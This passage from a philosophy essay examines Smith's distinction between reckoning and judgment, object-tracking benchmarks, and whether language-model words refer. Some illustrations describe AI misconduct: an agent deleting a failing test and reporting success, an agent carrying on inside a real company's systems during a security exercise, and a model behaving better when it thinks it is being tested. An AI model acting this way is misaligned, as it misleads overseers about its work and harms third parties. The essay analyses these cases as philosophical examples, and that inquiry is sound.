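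He could also object that the agent only compares one representation with another, such as a log entry with a list of folders. But the nurse depends on representations too, including charts, wristbands and what her colleagues tell her. In the passage about the stick, Smith himself says that representation lets a system deal properly with what is out of reach "via a vast network of social practices". If receipts and other people's reports can help the nurse keep track of Reyes, Smith needs another reason why they can't help the agent keep track of a stick. He would most likely say that the difference between the sticks doesn't matter to the agent, which is a separate argument.

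### Experiments with identical objects

Researchers have tested whether AI models can track one object among others that look identical. They use the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) built a test of 50 videos with cups and 50 with playing cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows three identical objects and five swaps. No single frame shows which object is the right one. But each object moves less than half the smallest distance between any two objects from one frame to the next, so a viewer who follows the movement can always tell which is which. All the existing models that Liu and Lee tried scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing.

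They also looked at an older test with real videos of cups, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 80%. In many of the videos, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another. Without those videos, its score fell to 36%, and to 31% on games with exactly three cups and at least one swap. Apparently the model had been finding the right cup by matching its appearance to a description, and could not follow a cup that looked like the others, which is the kind of failure Smith described.

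Liu and Lee explain why appearance makes such a difference. If each object has its own mark, a model only has to find the same mark in the last frame, but if the objects are identical, it has to combine every swap with the result of the earlier ones. Most current models are transformers, which process their input through a fixed number of layers. Liu and Lee proved that, for five or more identical objects, such a model cannot solve the problem for videos of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture about computational complexity.

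Scores improved within the year. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and added longer games. The 50-swap games follow the design of *MET-Bench* (2025), where each swap is a still picture showing which two shells change places. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would again give about 33%.

| System | Cup videos, 5 swaps | Cup videos, 16 swaps | Shell pictures, 50 swaps |
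|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning in text first | 84 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning in text first | 96 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM, trained on the games | 100 | 91 | 99 |

RecurrentVLM differs from the small Qwen model only in its attention layers, the layers that combine information from different parts of the video. Each one also reads its own output from earlier moments, so it can carry the ball's position forward. Ye and colleagues trained RecurrentVLM on cup and card games of up to 8 swaps and shell games of up to 30, then looked for the ball's position in the activity of each layer. In the version without this change, the position appeared one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left. In RecurrentVLM, they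 could read the position after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps. For these games, then, the obstacle was part of the model's design that engineers could change.

In the shell game, the cup stays the same while its description changes from "left" to "middle" to "right", which is the reverse of Smith's slot example, where the description stays the same while the object changes. A model that succeeds after 16 swaps can't be relying on any fixed description of the cup. It may update the description after each swap, but people also track a cup by noting where it has gone.

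But a model could do this without understanding that the cup is an object with a history. In the games with pictures, it could treat the problem as a puzzle about three positions. The models also see every swap, so unlike the user with the stick, they never have to allow for one they might have missed.

Other recent tests cover parts of what is missing. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent sees a book on a bed, then in a box and finally on a desk, and later has to act on the book's latest location. An agent that goes back to the bed has failed to update its record. The task tests whether an agent can correct a record about an object, but not whether it can tell the object from a duplicate. *Same or Not?* (2025) includes a task of judging whether two images show "the same or identical products". Two sticks of the same model would count as a match, so the task tests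 recognition of kinds of product, not of individual things.

Some agent memory systems come closer to what Smith required. *BetaMem* (2026) describes a system that checks the evidence before it updates a shared memory. It also mentions LT-Mem, which links identities across sessions and preserves uncertainty and competing hypotheses. An agent that could store "this is the cup I saw yesterday" and "this is another cup just like it" as competing hypotheses would represent the distinction that the copying computer could not.

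### What would count against Smith

A direct test would combine identical objects with a swap that the system doesn't see. Suppose a robot puts a letter in the left one of two identical boxes and leaves the room, and someone then swaps the boxes. When the robot comes back, it will probably go to the box on the left. A person would make the same mistake, so it isn't evidence either way. The experimenter then tells the robot that the boxes were swapped. If the robot has in mind the particular box it used, it should look for the letter in the box on the right and withdraw any conclusions about its box that it drew from examining the one on the left.

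In another version, each box has a label and the experimenter swaps only the labels. Once the robot learns this, it should stay with the box on the left. If it follows the label, it was looking for whatever box had that label. The experimenter would also need to vary the objects and how the robot learns of the swap, so that the robot couldn't succeed by repeating a familiar story.

If a robot lost track after dozens of exchanges, that would be weak evidence for Smith, because people lose track too. It would be much better evidence if the robot failed to understand a single exchange after being told about it. If a robot passed these tests consistently, the example of the stick would give no reason to deny that it was directed at its own box. Smith could still object that nothing is at stake for the robot, but he would then need to show that being directed at a particular thing requires having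 something at stake.

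## Whether a system must care about being right

Smith holds that even a robot that passed every test with the swapped boxes would not take its box as an object unless it cared whether it had the right one. He sets this requirement in the second half of his argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and uses it to separate "reckoning" from "judgment".

### Reckoning and judgment

The word "reckoning" comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is only reckoning, or calculation. Haugeland calls this the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. Smith gave the word a more exact meaning in a passage that Drossbucket quotes. In his sense, a system reckons when it handles representations, or behaves in other ways that people can interpret as being about the world, without understanding what its representations are about or being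 able to hold their content "to account". The hospital's program reckons when it compares Ana Reyes's temperature with a limit and sets off an alarm. Reckoning can also be very sophisticated, and Mitchell's examples in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* include winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and predicting protein structures.

In the same passage, Smith described judgment as the understanding that can take objects to be objects, knows the difference between appearance and reality, is committed to its own existence and to the world, and defers to objects. Elsewhere in the book, he described it as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. He compared this to phronesis, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom, and said it is what we find missing when we complain that someone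 lacks judgment.

Someone can fit one of the two descriptions without fitting the other. A burglar may realise that the painting on the wall is a copy and that the original is in the safe. He can tell appearance from reality and cares very much about the difference, but he has little or no ethical commitment. Only the description in terms of objects bears on whether a system can take something as an object, so a machine could fall far short of practical wisdom and still do so.

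Smith's definition of reckoning also includes a lack of understanding. Calling a chatbot a reckoning system therefore implies that it doesn't understand, and that conclusion needs support from Smith's conditions for judgment.

### What a system must be able to do

To take an object as an object, according to Smith, a system must:

1. distinguish how things appear from how they are;
2. distinguish what is actually so from what is merely possible, and both from what is impossible;
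3. defer to the world when its representation and the world disagree;
4. take itself to be a knower;
5. care about the difference between being right and being wrong.

Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a first-person essay that summarizes the argument, gives an example of how the first four work together. The writer imagines seeing a cup of coffee leap two inches into the air by itself. He would not believe it, and would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had bumped the desk or that an earthquake had started. Because he thinks such a leap is impossible, he treats what he saw as a sign of a mistake and tries to find the mistake. To suspect that he blinked, he must think of himself as someone whose view of the cup can be wrong.

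A simple program can do part of this. Suppose the hospital's program rejects any body temperature below 25 degrees as a sensor fault. If the sensor falls on the floor and reads 12 degrees, the program won't conclude that the patient has cooled. But people have survived body temperatures below 14 degrees after falling into icy water. If an ambulance brings in a skier pulled from under the ice, a good nurse will doubt the rule instead of the reading, while the program will keep rejecting correct readings. The Scientific American essay similarly argues that judgment requires holding one's ways of dividing up the world to account, as well as one's particular beliefs.

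The example counts only against machines that apply a fixed rule. A current language model that read the ambulance crew's notes would probably point out that the low reading could be genuine. It would then be questioning the rule in light of the case, at least in its words. The robot that maps a building also allows for its own mistakes, since it can attribute a mismatch to a slipping wheel. This is a very minimal form of taking oneself to be a knower, but it serves the same purpose as suspecting that one has blinked.

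### Deference and checking

A nurse who fetches a second thermometer, unlike a machine that compares two readings, is trying to find out Reyes's temperature. If she only wanted the readings to agree, she could cross one out, but that would tell her nothing more about Reyes. If both thermometers showed 37 degrees while Reyes was shivering and flushed, the nurse would still look for an error.

A system therefore shows whether it defers to the world by how it treats easy ways of removing a disagreement. Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It can find the fault or delete the test. If it deletes the test and reports success, it has deferred to the report rather than the program. If it leaves the test alone, looks for the fault and admits when it can't find it, it acts much more like the nurse.

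Hauser, in a joint review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and *Cloud Ethics*, argues that AI systems increasingly create parts of social reality, such as credit scores, so deferring to the world can mean deferring to the output of an algorithm. If a lender's model gives a woman a score of 580, that is her score, and there is no independent score for the model to get wrong. But the lender uses the score to predict whether she will repay a loan. She may repay it in full, so the prediction can still be wrong about something the model didn't create. The difficulty is more serious if the low score raises her interest rate and so causes her to default. The model has then helped to make its own prediction true, so her default is poor evidence that the model was right about her beforehand.

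### Where the demand for caring comes from

Smith took the last condition from his friend John Haugeland. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), which discusses what it takes to follow ordinary talk and stories, Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He thought a reader who had never cared about their own life or reputation could not understand why a character feels guilty or risks death to keep a promise.

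In essays collected as *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland extended the demand from stories to objects. In chess, for example, whether a piece of wood is a bishop depends on rules about how it may move, and players keep those rules in force by refusing to accept violations. If a bishop seems to have moved straight up the board, a player looks again, suspects a knocked table or a cheat, and puts the piece back. A player who accepted any position would no longer be playing chess and would have no bishops to think about. Haugeland thought scientists hold on to their standards in a similar way when a measurement seems to show something their theory rules out. They check the instrument first, but may eventually have to give up the theory.

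Krishnan (2020) places Smith in a tradition that also includes Hubert Dreyfus, an early philosophical critic of AI. Both drew on Martin Heidegger, who described a human being as one for whom its own existence is an issue. Krishnan calls the resulting conditions on intelligence "quasi-existentialist". This background explains why Smith's conditions include both commitment to one's own existence and the ability to tell a thing from its appearance.

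Mitchell reports that Smith called this caring "dispassionate passion", and Smith did not mean strong emotion by it. A fair judge, for example, can want very much to reach the right verdict without wanting either side to win.

### From right and wrong to mattering

As Mitchell quotes him, Smith required both that there be right and wrong for a system and that the difference matter to it. His reasoning from one to the other can be set out like this:

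1. To take an object as an object, a system must treat its representation as answerable to the object.
2. It does so only if there is a right and wrong for the system itself, and not just for the people who use it.
3. There is a right and wrong for the system itself only if the difference matters to it.
4. Nothing matters to present AI systems.
5. So no present AI system takes an object as an object.

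The adder that drops a carry supports the second step, because only its users treat its sums as wrong. Smith similarly complained that computers in general "represent the world in ways that matter to us, not to them".

The third and fourth steps are harder to assess because something can matter to a system in several ways. An error may change what the system does, for example by making it stop and look again. It may also make the system better or worse off, as a wrong dose harms a patient. Or the system may mind being wrong, as a conscientious nurse does. If changing behaviour is enough, the third step is plausible but the fourth is false, since errors already change what robots and AI agents do. If the system has to mind, the fourth step is much more plausible, but the third needs an argument, because a system might judge its map by whether it matches a building without minding anything.

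Smith could answer that a change in behaviour counts as a correction only if the standard used to judge it belongs to the system. Suppose an engineer reverses one sign in the robot's program, so that each new reading moves its estimate away from the true position. The robot will now spoil its map as persistently as it used to improve it, and nothing in it opposes the change. The nurse, by contrast, would object if someone told her to record false temperatures, and she applies the same standard to other things she does.

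This is a real difference between the nurse and a simple robot, but it comes in degrees. A more complicated robot could detect that its predictions had become worse, trace this to the reversed sign and restore the old setting. It would then be acting to keep its standard, although an engineer could disable that safeguard too. In this sense, a system cares to the extent that a standard is firmly built into everything it does. Such caring needn't involve any feeling, and it gives no reason to separate all machines from all people.

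David Chapman had not yet read the book when he commented on Drossbucket's review, but he guessed that the book's main point was that original intentionality requires "actually caring about the world" and that we have no clear understanding of what such caring could be. If he was right, the third step relies on the idea that most needs explaining.

### Whether an indifferent person still refers

A hospital clerk copies "Reyes, 39 degrees" from one form to another. He doesn't care whether it is true and wouldn't check if someone questioned it. He has still referred to Reyes, and if her temperature is 37, he has written something false about her. People often talk about others without caring whether what they say is true, as gossips do.

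The best reply is that the clerk is indifferent only in this case. He would soon notice if the hospital paid his wages to another man with the same name, and he learned to use names in situations where confusing people had consequences. Even a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it. On this view, a system doesn't have to care about each thing it refers to, but getting things right must be able to matter to it.

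This reply saves the condition by weakening it. The clerk's concern about his wages doesn't connect him with Reyes, so it can only help by giving him the general idea that he might be wrong about somebody. Perhaps children acquire that idea because mistakes hurt or disappoint them, but that would be a fact about how people learn it, and a machine might learn it another way, such as through training on its own errors. The reply explains why caring would matter to thought in general, but it doesn't show that nothing could think about Reyes without caring.

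The full ideal of judgment is even less suitable as a condition of reference. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception "highly idealized", though possibly an appropriate standard for intelligence. Hauser wishes that Smith had said more about people who lack judgment, such as racists and sexists. A racist's beliefs about his neighbours may be false and resistant to all evidence, but they are still about his neighbours. If they weren't, they could not be unjust to those neighbours. Smith didn't think that people usually live up to the ideal. In an interview with the University of Toronto, he said that not everybody does tasks such as driving to a high standard (Brocklehurst, 2018, *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*).

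### Responsibility and reference

Perhaps caring explains why we hold someone responsible for a claim, but not how the claim comes to be about anything. Schrier notes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that in ethics and law, someone must have a stake in an outcome to be accountable for a decision about it. If a nurse records Reyes's temperature as 37 degrees when it is 39, and Reyes goes untreated, the hospital can ask the nurse to explain herself. She can apologise, make amends or lose her job. None of this is possible for the hospital's program, because it has nothing to lose.

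But the program's entry would be just as false as the nurse's, and false about the same woman. Reyes went untreated partly because the entry was about her, and that is why anybody is looking for someone to blame. *Denotation Without Answerability* helpfully separates three questions: whether a sentence produced by a language model can refer to the world, whether the model can reliably determine that the reference succeeded, and whether anything could make the system answer for its failures. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the others without contradiction.

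Smith's best reply is that a speaker takes responsibility for a claim in making it, not only afterwards if it turns out to be wrong. A nurse who tells a colleague that Reyes has a fever is vouching for it. The colleague can ask how she knows, and if she says she has no idea, she has withdrawn what she appeared to claim. A recording of the same words on a loop vouches for nothing. On this view, a system that can't take any responsibility only produces words that look like claims.

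Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Application*, offer an account of how an AI system could make a claim without caring about being right. They combine two theories and leave out the features of each that are specific to people. One theory holds that a claim's content lies in an act of applying a predicate to something. The other, teleosemantics, explains what a state is about by its function. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a system could apply "has a fever" to Reyes, and be wrong by the standard of its function, without vouching for anything in the way a person does. Smith could object that the designers supplied the function. But he already accepted that a state can be right or wrong about something without any caring, since his super-sunflower can face the wrong way although it doesn't care about the sun.

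The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses Smith's argument to show that a machine's symbols are about nothing. Smith didn't use it that way, since he required caring only of a system that is to take an object as an object and hold itself to getting that object right. Doing so is closer to vouching for a claim than to referring to something, and it is much more reasonable to require commitment for that.

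### Whether survival supplies the stakes

According to the Scientific American essay, a system with judgment must face "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable". Schrier reads Smith as holding that all living creatures have some commitment to the world, because their decisions can be matters of life or death. He suggests that what machines lack may be a body that suffers the consequences rather than a better brain.

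If having survival at stake is enough, simple organisms qualify too easily. Bacteria swim towards chemicals that usually indicate food, but some chemicals they can't feed on also attract them. A bacterium that kept following one of these would starve. Its survival is at stake, and in a real sense it has gone wrong, but nobody supposes that it takes the chemical to be an object.

Smith could reply that stakes are only one of his conditions. The bacterium fails the others because it can't distinguish apparent food from real food or suspect itself of a mistake. This answers the objection about bacteria, but it doesn't explain what vulnerability would add to a machine that does better on the other conditions. An engineer could easily make a robot's continued operation depend on its map, so that a bad enough error would leave it stranded with a flat battery. Few people would think that this change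 made the robot take cupboards to be objects if it hadn't done so before.

Being vulnerable isn't the same as caring, since a vase is vulnerable and nothing matters to it. People also care about getting things right when their survival is not in question. A mathematician may spend ten years on a problem about prime numbers, and the nurse's own life is not at risk if she takes Reyes's temperature badly. Living bodies do differ from vases and most robots because they constantly repair and maintain themselves. This may be how caring began in animals, but that would only explain its origin. Mitchell instead suggests, as only her own view, that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no "self" for which anything is at stake.

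### Taking the real world for an exercise

AI agents that work in simulated settings allow a sharper test of whether the difference between appearance and reality matters to a system. Suppose an agent in a computer security exercise is supposed to deal only with an imitation company, but because of a setup error it enters the systems of a real one. In its notes, it describes the real company as part of the exercise.

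This looks like the failure Smith had in mind, but an agent can mistake a real company for a simulated one only if it can represent the difference. Hospital staff who expect a fire drill may likewise ignore a real alarm, and this doesn't show that they have no grasp of reality. The agent's mistake was also fairly reasonable if the organisers had told it that everything it could reach was simulated.

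We would learn more from how the agent responded to evidence that the company was real. It may have found the names of real customers and stopped, found no such evidence, or written that the company was probably real and carried on. The last case would fit Smith's complaint best, because the agent would have noticed that the company was probably real and ignored it. But a burglar also knows that the house is real. Indifference to harming people is a moral failing that is compatible with a very accurate view of what is real. An agent that carried on might be following its instructions, or giving more weight to finishing the task than to the damage.

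Suppose another model, while working through a task, often writes that it is probably being tested. This seems to be evidence on the other side, since the remark is about whether the model's situation is what it appears to be. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model writes the same thing when nobody is testing it. If the remark appears in 80 out of 100 tests and 76 out of 100 ordinary tasks, it hardly distinguishes them. If the figures are 80 and 5, the model can distinguish tests from ordinary tasks, but it may do so by detecting things that test designers tend to write, such as invented company names and unusually tidy files. A system could sort texts this way without any idea of a world beyond them.

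If a model behaved better when it believed it was being tested, that would show that the difference between a test and real use affected its conduct. But the model might be responding to the prospect of a good score, without caring about being right. Similarly, a pupil who works only when the teacher is watching knows that the teacher is real but doesn't care about the subject.

A better measure would be how much trouble an agent takes to find out. Let *p* be the probability that the company is real, *L* the damage that the agent would do if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping to ask. Stopping is worth it when

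*p* × *L* > *c*

If past exercises were nearly always simulated, *p*, the probability that the company is real, may be only 0.01. But if the damage would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay caused by asking, the expected damage is still 100 times as bad as the delay. An agent that cared about the real company would therefore ask even when it was fairly sure the company was simulated, and would ask more readily as the possible damage increased. Experimenters could vary the probability and the damage separately and see whether the agent responds to both.

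Even a clear result would not settle the dispute between Smith and his critics. An agent that never asked might, like a careless person, be badly trained rather than incapable of caring. If it always asked at the right moment, Smith could say that its designers had given it the value of *L*. His critics would answer that parents and teachers give children many of their values too. The two sides would still disagree about what makes a standard a system's own.

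### How strong Smith's claim is

In 2019 Smith wrote that neither deep learning, nor any other form of "second-wave" AI, nor any proposal yet made for a third wave, would lead to genuine intelligence. By the first wave he meant symbolic AI, and by the second the machine learning that replaced it. His prediction covers today's language models, which came to prominence later but are a form of deep learning. The Scientific American essay also says that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not bring second-wave systems to human level.

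Smith did not claim that a machine with judgment is impossible. According to Schrier, he was explicitly sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments don't rule out genuinely intelligent AI in theory. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the book, Smith limited his claim to "AI as currently conceived". Mitchell quotes him as expecting that people would soon have to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures", and he told Brocklehurst that anyone who frames the debate as people against AI is "sunk". His university's obituary reports that he thought AI "unlikely" to become capable of judgment. That puts his claim too weakly, because he was agnostic only about approaches that nobody had yet thought of.

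Smith's book attracted attention beyond philosophy. The University of Toronto notes reviews in the Times Literary Supplement and the London Review of Books, and quotes the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who praised its account of the "profound conceptual obstacles" to human-level machines. Shanahan described obstacles that researchers still need to overcome, which is closer to Smith's claim than a permanent barrier would be.

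Pamuk's essay also raises the suspicion that such definitions of intelligence change as machines improve. In the eighteenth century, people regarded great feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but once machines could calculate, calculation came to seem mindless. Smith may seem to have changed the definition in the same way, since he asked for care and commitment just when machines had become good at recognising faces, but Haugeland had complained as early as 1979 that computers don't give a damn. A more serious difficulty is that if genuine intelligence requires caring, success at a task can't refute a prediction about genuine intelligence. Hauser credits Smith with showing how to determine whether a system is capable of judgment. Smith's conditions about noticing and correcting mistakes do give investigators something to look for, but he left it much less clear how they could find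 out whether a machine minds making mistakes.

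## Whether the words a language model produces refer

The hospital clerk who copies "Reyes, 39 degrees" without caring whether it is true still writes about Ana Reyes, because the name he copies is hers. Several philosophers think that the words in a language model's output can similarly refer to people and things, because humans used those words to refer to them in the text the model was trained on.

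Suppose a local history website has a single page about Ida Corran, who kept a lighthouse from 1871 to 1889, and a language model learned from that page along with billions of others. When a user asks about the lighthouse, the model writes "Ida Corran kept the light for eighteen years", which is true. It then adds "Her successor was Osric Pellam", but it made up that name, and her successor was John Hale. The same process produced both sentences, and a reader who knows nothing about the lighthouse can't tell which one to trust.

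### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

In Kripke's causal theory of names, somebody first gives the name to its bearer, either in the bearer's presence (Kripke called this a baptism) or by a description, such as "whoever built this wall". The name then passes from one speaker to the next. In Kripke's example, Richard Feynman's parents name their baby and talk about him to friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A man at the far end of the chain knows only that Feynman was a physicist. He heard the name in the marketplace, has forgotten who mentioned it and would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. He still refers to Feynman, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

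The rival view, which philosophers associate with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, is that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker connects with it. The man in the marketplace is a problem for this view because he knows too little, but a speaker whose information is wrong is a worse problem. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. According to that sentence, Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it, so the only description Luke has fits Gödel. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano, but if descriptions settled reference, he would be saying something true about Gödel.

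Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". But the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "water" already referred to H<sub>2</sub>O before chemists worked out its composition, since the chemists found out what water was and did not give the word a new meaning.

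Putnam also pointed out that most people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", the sentence is still false, so the speaker's word "beech" refers to beeches. The speaker relies on people who can tell the trees apart, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. This deference to other speakers differs from the deference to the world that Smith required of judgment, and it depends on experts, such as botanists, who have to look at the trees themselves.

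### Training text as a link to the world

Sceptics often argue that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that strings alone don't determine reference, but deny that a model receives only strings. Their argument has four steps:

1. A speaker can refer to something without having met it, recognising it or knowing anything true and informative about it.
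2. What makes the speaker's word refer is the history that connects this use of the word with the thing.
3. The text a model learns from consists of words that have such histories.
4. So a word in the model's output refers if the model's use of it continues that history in the right way.

A speaker can use a word to refer without knowing the word's history. Luke is wrong about where "Peano" came from, but his use of the name still refers. For the same reason, Bender and Koller's octopus example doesn't refute Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. Bender and Koller asked whether a learner could discover from text alone how words relate to things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words have that relation, even if the learner hasn't discovered it. For Putnam's ant, the answer to both questions is no, because nothing connects its trail with Churchill.

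The fourth step is conditional, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that its condition holds. Their main evidence that models continue the history is that models talk in ordinary ways and so look like members of our speech community. By their own standards this is weak evidence, since fluent talk without such a history wouldn't refer to anything. The way the model acquired its words is better evidence. If nobody had written about Ida Corran, the model would almost certainly not have produced her name in an answer about that lighthouse.

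They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Most people would agree that Izzy has referred to Peano. The case is persuasive against the view that reference requires the senses. But Izzy is human and apparently wants to get out, so he may well intend to use words as his correspondents do. His case therefore doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

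### Whether each link needs an intention

Kripke himself said that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. In his example, someone who hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" has taken over the sound of the name but not its reference. In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that these intentions hold the chain together. On Kripke's account, a causal history without them wouldn't pass the reference on.

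Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish versions of the requirement. The requirement can't be that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. Nor can it be that they think about their speech community, because small children use names without doing so. A more plausible requirement is an unspoken intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

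Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to explain reference without the intention Kripke requires, and assumes that models have no mental states at all. When people use a name they already know, they usually do so automatically, so Koch thinks it is enough that they don't intend to change its reference. When they first learn a name, something must make them continue the use they learned from. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in a language model by adjusting the model until it uses words as its training texts do. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, and building a machine so that such cases can't occur would serve the same purpose.

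A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark's name is Napoleon, and the chatbot will then discuss Napoleon's diet of ants. Koch can say that the user has started a new chain and the chatbot has joined it. That is plausible, but it means that the chain a given use of "Napoleon" belongs to depends on the conversation as well as on training.

Green's reply to Koch, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes his claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Some of those texts record a person describing a beach ball in front of her as red, or apologising, or giving a warning. A model without senses can't see a ball and describe it, and Koch doesn't credit models with what it takes to apologise. Koch could answer that he only needs the words to refer to the same things, since a dead man's widow and a quiz contestant can use his name very differently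 and both refer to him.

Green also thinks Koch overlooks intentions that we don't consciously form, like those that guide walking. If a woman who had mentioned Barack Obama several times told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would doubt that she had been referring to him, although she satisfies Koch's condition for later uses of a name. Her denial casts much more doubt on whom she meant than on whose name she used, so the example is better evidence about speaker reference than about word reference.

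*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a more basic objection to Koch, that the model never joins a chain of communication because training uses text as data about which words follow which. In the same way, someone can count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is poor evidence because, according to ChatGPT's output, the account repeats published descriptions. The comparison with counting also leaves out that the model gives the user Ida Corran's name in a true sentence about her lighthouse, rather than just a number. Whether that is enough to pass on a reference depends on whether every chain must meet Kripke's condition or the condition only describes how people pass on references.

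### From names to the label "high risk"

Koch extends his argument to words for kinds. Kripke suggested that "gold" got its reference much as a name does. Somebody in effect decided that the word would apply to the substance in certain samples, and other people picked it up. Koch follows the philosopher Christian Nimtz in applying this account to any word that covers whatever is suitably related to actual samples. Such words include social terms like "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. If training can pass on the reference of "Ida Corran", it can also pass on the reference of "gold".

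Ostertag argues that history can't settle what a word for a kind of thing refers to in the first place. To explain why "water" refers to one thing rather than another, we have to cite something that is true of only the first. We can explain why it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than XYZ by pointing out that only H<sub>2</sub>O was present when people on Earth used the word. But this doesn't explain why it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than oxygen, because every molecule of H<sub>2</sub>O contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was always present too.

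Ostertag tries several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in scientific work only for pure samples. But then we need to know how ordinary speakers defer to those uses and not to a chemist's request for a glass of water. Chemists' uses also vary, since one who needs a warm water bath will accept tap water, while one studying isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) will not. Ostertag concludes that history without beliefs, experiences or abilities to discriminate can't explain the reference of "water".

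Ostertag is right about how words get their reference. Whoever named the baby Ida Corran was also in the presence of the baby's nose, so something other than presence made the name refer to her rather than to her nose. But the model took over the name after people had already settled its reference, using whatever beliefs and intentions that required. The example of oxygen therefore isn't evidence against inherited reference, and Ostertag's case against models has to rest on Kripke's condition. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions or if deference isn't essential, but he doubts that either is true.

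Cappelen and Dever think that externalists have built too much human psychology into their theories. They propose to take an existing theory, remove what is peculiar to people and keep the general pattern. Their example is a credit model that labels a loan applicant "high risk". The loan officer takes the label to mean that the applicant probably won't repay. The model's calculations only turn some numbers into others, so they don't show that the label means this. An externalist would look at how the label came into use. If the bank's staff trained the model on past borrowers and labelled those who had failed to repay "high risk", those borrowers help fix what the label means, as samples of gold do for "gold", and the label is about failing to repay. It would still be about failing to repay if the model had come to rely on applicants' postcodes, and it could be false of a reliable applicant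 from a poor district.

Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea about names from Gareth Evans, who noticed that a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but travellers mistakenly used it for the island, and it became the island's name. Evans concluded that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers connect with it, even if much of that information is false. Cappelen and Dever apply this to the information a system receives in training. The history page is the source of nearly everything the model connects with "Ida Corran", and Corran is the source of what is on the page.

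Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out a strange consequence. Millions of men are named Muhammad. If the main source of a model's information about the name is a famous boxer, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

This is a good objection to any rule based only on training. An example in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that the rule should also take account of the history of the particular message, as well as the history of the word. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and a bank's computer sends it a message addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the message is for the one who filled in the form that led to it. Similarly, the Muhammad whose credit record the model has been given is the source of the information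 it is using at that moment.

### The argument that a model's output means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's words have no meaning and therefore don't refer to anything. In their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker's intentions and related attitudes give them one, and language models lack those attitudes.

Their first example is a woman, Sita, who says "a bat is stuck in the window", believing it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, what she meant by "bat" determined what she said, although her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence on what the speaker means in pronouns,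 and in words like "tall", which can mean tall for a five-year-old.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer a possible objection, that intentions are only needed to choose between meanings a word already has. They reply that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even among real ones, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but only footwear in Canadian English. Something must connect a speaker with one set of conventions, and they think it is her beliefs about what words mean and her intentions in using them. These can be implicit, so Sita needn't think about conventions as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

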